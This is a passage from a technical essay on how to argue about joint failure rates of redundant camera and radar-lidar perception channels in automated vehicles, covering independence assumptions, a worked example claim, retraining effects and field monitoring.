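Weast, writing for Intel in 2020, makes a practical case for multiplying the hours between failures of separate subsystems. The target is 10 million hours of driving between safety-relevant sensing failures. A camera subsystem and a radar–lidar subsystem would each need to achieve 10,000 hours, and multiplying these, which assumes that the two fail independently, gives 100 million. A fleet of 100 cars could test one subsystem for 10,000 hours in a few months. Testing a single combined system for millions of hours would be impractical,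 especially since each software update would restart the test. Mobileye's 2017 paper on safe self-driving cars made a similar assumption about radar and cameras.

If the subsystems are independent, Weast's calculation probably overestimates how often they fail together, because it treats two failures in the same hour as simultaneous, although many sensing failures may last only seconds. But if the radar–lidar subsystem shares a fraction c of the camera's failures, joint failures occur every 10,000/c hours. To meet the 10-million-hour target, c must be at most 1 in 1,000.

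Using separate sensors does not establish such a low value. In Cao and colleagues' road data, the camera detector missed a third of the nearby objects that the lidar detector missed. That fraction does not apply to Weast's subsystems, which would fail far less often, but it gives no reason to expect 1 in 1,000 either.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues instead that developers must measure independence on the pair and cannot infer it from an organisation chart. In *Mitigating potential deviations*, their guidance for the automotive industry, Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov likewise treat the correlation between failures as the key factor in how much diversity helps, but they still regard diverse redundancy as fundamental to safety.

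As shown earlier, proving by joint testing that the channels share few enough failures takes as much data as testing the pair directly, here about 30 million hours. Someone who insists on this evidence may be asking for more than any developer can collect before launch.

Testing each channel separately is still useful because it finds many faults with little effort and shows whether the channel is good enough to keep. Multiplying the channels' miss rates predicts how often they will all miss together, assuming they fail independently, and the joint test checks that prediction. If the team needs a lower failure rate than joint tests can support, it needs another kind of argument, such as one based on Bloomfield and Rushby's verified guard.

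### A model claim and how to test it

Pai defines the failure probability of a fixed network as the total probability of the inputs on which its output is wrong. For two channels under 1oo2 voting, the same definition gives

$$P(\text{both fail}) = \sum_x 1_A(x)\,1_B(x)\,\Pr(x),$$

where 1_A(x) is 1 if channel A fails on encounter x and 0 otherwise, 1_B(x) does the same for channel B, and Pr(x) is the probability of that encounter in use. A claim therefore has to specify both builds and the conditions in which they will operate. The following example is invented.

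| Part of the claim | Example | How an assessor can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Pair | Camera build 4.2 and radar build 2.7, on named processors | Compare the tested files with those in the car |
| Joint failure | Neither channel reports a pedestrian in time to stop | Recount a sample from raw recordings, including late detections |
| Operating domain | City roads up to 50 km/h, with visibility above 200 metres | Test near these limits and check how the car detects that it has crossed them |
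| Voting rule | 1oo2, so either channel can brake | Silence each channel in turn and check that the other still brakes |
| Bound | At most 1 joint failure in 10,000 encounters, with 95% confidence | Recalculate it and check that the team fixed the test size in advance |
| Evidence | 2 joint failures in 65,000 independent encounters, representative of use | Relabel a sample and look for clusters by drive or weather |
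| Expiry | Any change to a build, its suppliers or the operating domain, or after 24 months | Pick a recent change and ask which tests the team repeated |

Two joint failures give an upper limit of about 6.3 for the expected count, or 0.97 per 10,000 encounters. The claim does not depend on the channels being independent or on their separate miss rates. If each channel missed 0.3% of pedestrians, multiplying their miss rates as if they were independent would give 0.09 joint misses per 10,000, less than a tenth of the claimed bound.

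Electronic faults may need separate evidence. BSI's worked example of ISO/PAS 8800 covers errors caused by the limitations of a traffic-sign recogniser and leaves faults in the computer running it to other analyses. A safety case for two channels has to add the joint failures caused by model limitations to those caused by electronic faults.

An assessor should also look for a counterexample to the independence claim. The provenance and lineage records show where the channels share labels, a backbone or an unknown source, and the assessor can stage encounters that target those shared dependencies. If both channels miss every crouching child, the average rate of joint failure may be within the bound because such encounters are rare, but the developer would still have to correct the fault or justify leaving it in place.

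### Changes that void the claim

Retraining either network can change which encounters it misses, even if its overall miss rate stays the same. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for the UK nuclear regulator, discusses the harder case of a system that keeps learning in operation. Developers would have to show that every possible change in its behaviour is safe, which Adelard considers infeasible in most cases. Releasing a fixed network at intervals avoids this problem, but each release needs a new assessment.

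If only channel B has changed, the team can replay the old sensor recordings through B's new build and reuse A's results, provided developers did not train B on the test encounters. If they added the two joint misses to B's training data, a repeat test with no joint misses would be weak evidence about new encounters, so the team would need to test on fresh ones.

A shared data loop can make two channels less independent even when their networks have separate training sets. Suppose each channel misses 100 of 10,000 pedestrians, including 20 that both miss. Engineers collect cases in which the channels disagree and use them to improve both. If this removes half of the separate misses, each channel now misses 60, but both still miss the same 20 because those cases never appear as disagreements.

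The result is worse if engineers use A's outputs as labels for B. Pedestrians that A misses then enter B's training data as background. In the extreme case, B learns to miss all 80 pedestrians that only A used to miss, and joint misses rise from 20 to 100. B also agrees with A more often, so someone who checks only their agreement would see an improvement.

A supplier can also introduce a common cause without changing its product's name, for example by switching to the other channel's backbone or labelling subcontractor. Contracts should require suppliers to report such changes before delivery. Until the supplier provides details of a change, the team should suspend any part of the claim that relies on separation between the channels.

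The joint miss rate can also rise while both networks stay the same, because a new kind of electric scooter or a move to a foggier city changes Pr(x).

### Recording coincident failures and near misses

ISO 21448 requires field monitoring after release. Betschinske and colleagues explain that this includes checking whether the original estimate of the remaining risk was accurate. For redundant components, *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) recommends continuously monitoring differences in their behaviour, which finds cases where one channel fails and the other works. These cases are worth recording as near misses because the system had only one working channel left.

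But this monitoring cannot find joint misses. In the example with 20 joint misses, it would record only the 160 misses by a single channel. If joint misses doubled to 40 while each channel still missed 100, disagreements would fall to 120, so a falling disagreement rate can mean that the pair has become less safe.

Engineers need other ways to find joint misses, such as examining crashes, sudden braking and driver interventions. If neither channel reports a pedestrian until the person is 15 metres away, engineers can replay the recording to see whether the person was already visible at 40 metres. If so, both channels were late, even if the car stopped in time. A random sample of ordinary drives, labelled by people who have not seen either channel's output, can reveal joint misses that had no consequences.

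Each record should contain the raw data and timed outputs from both channels, the exact builds, and the weather and lighting. Investigators should enter the root cause and the coupling factor separately, and mark either one unknown until they have evidence for it. They also need the number of encounters examined to calculate a failure rate.

The safety case should state in advance which results will suspend the claim. Suppose the team labels a random sample of 20,000 encounters a year. If joint misses occurred at the claimed limit of 1 in 10,000, the team would expect to find two a year, and would find six or more in fewer than 2% of years. Six would therefore be a reasonable threshold for suspension. A single joint miss should be enough to reopen the analysis if it reveals a shared cause that the safety case left out.
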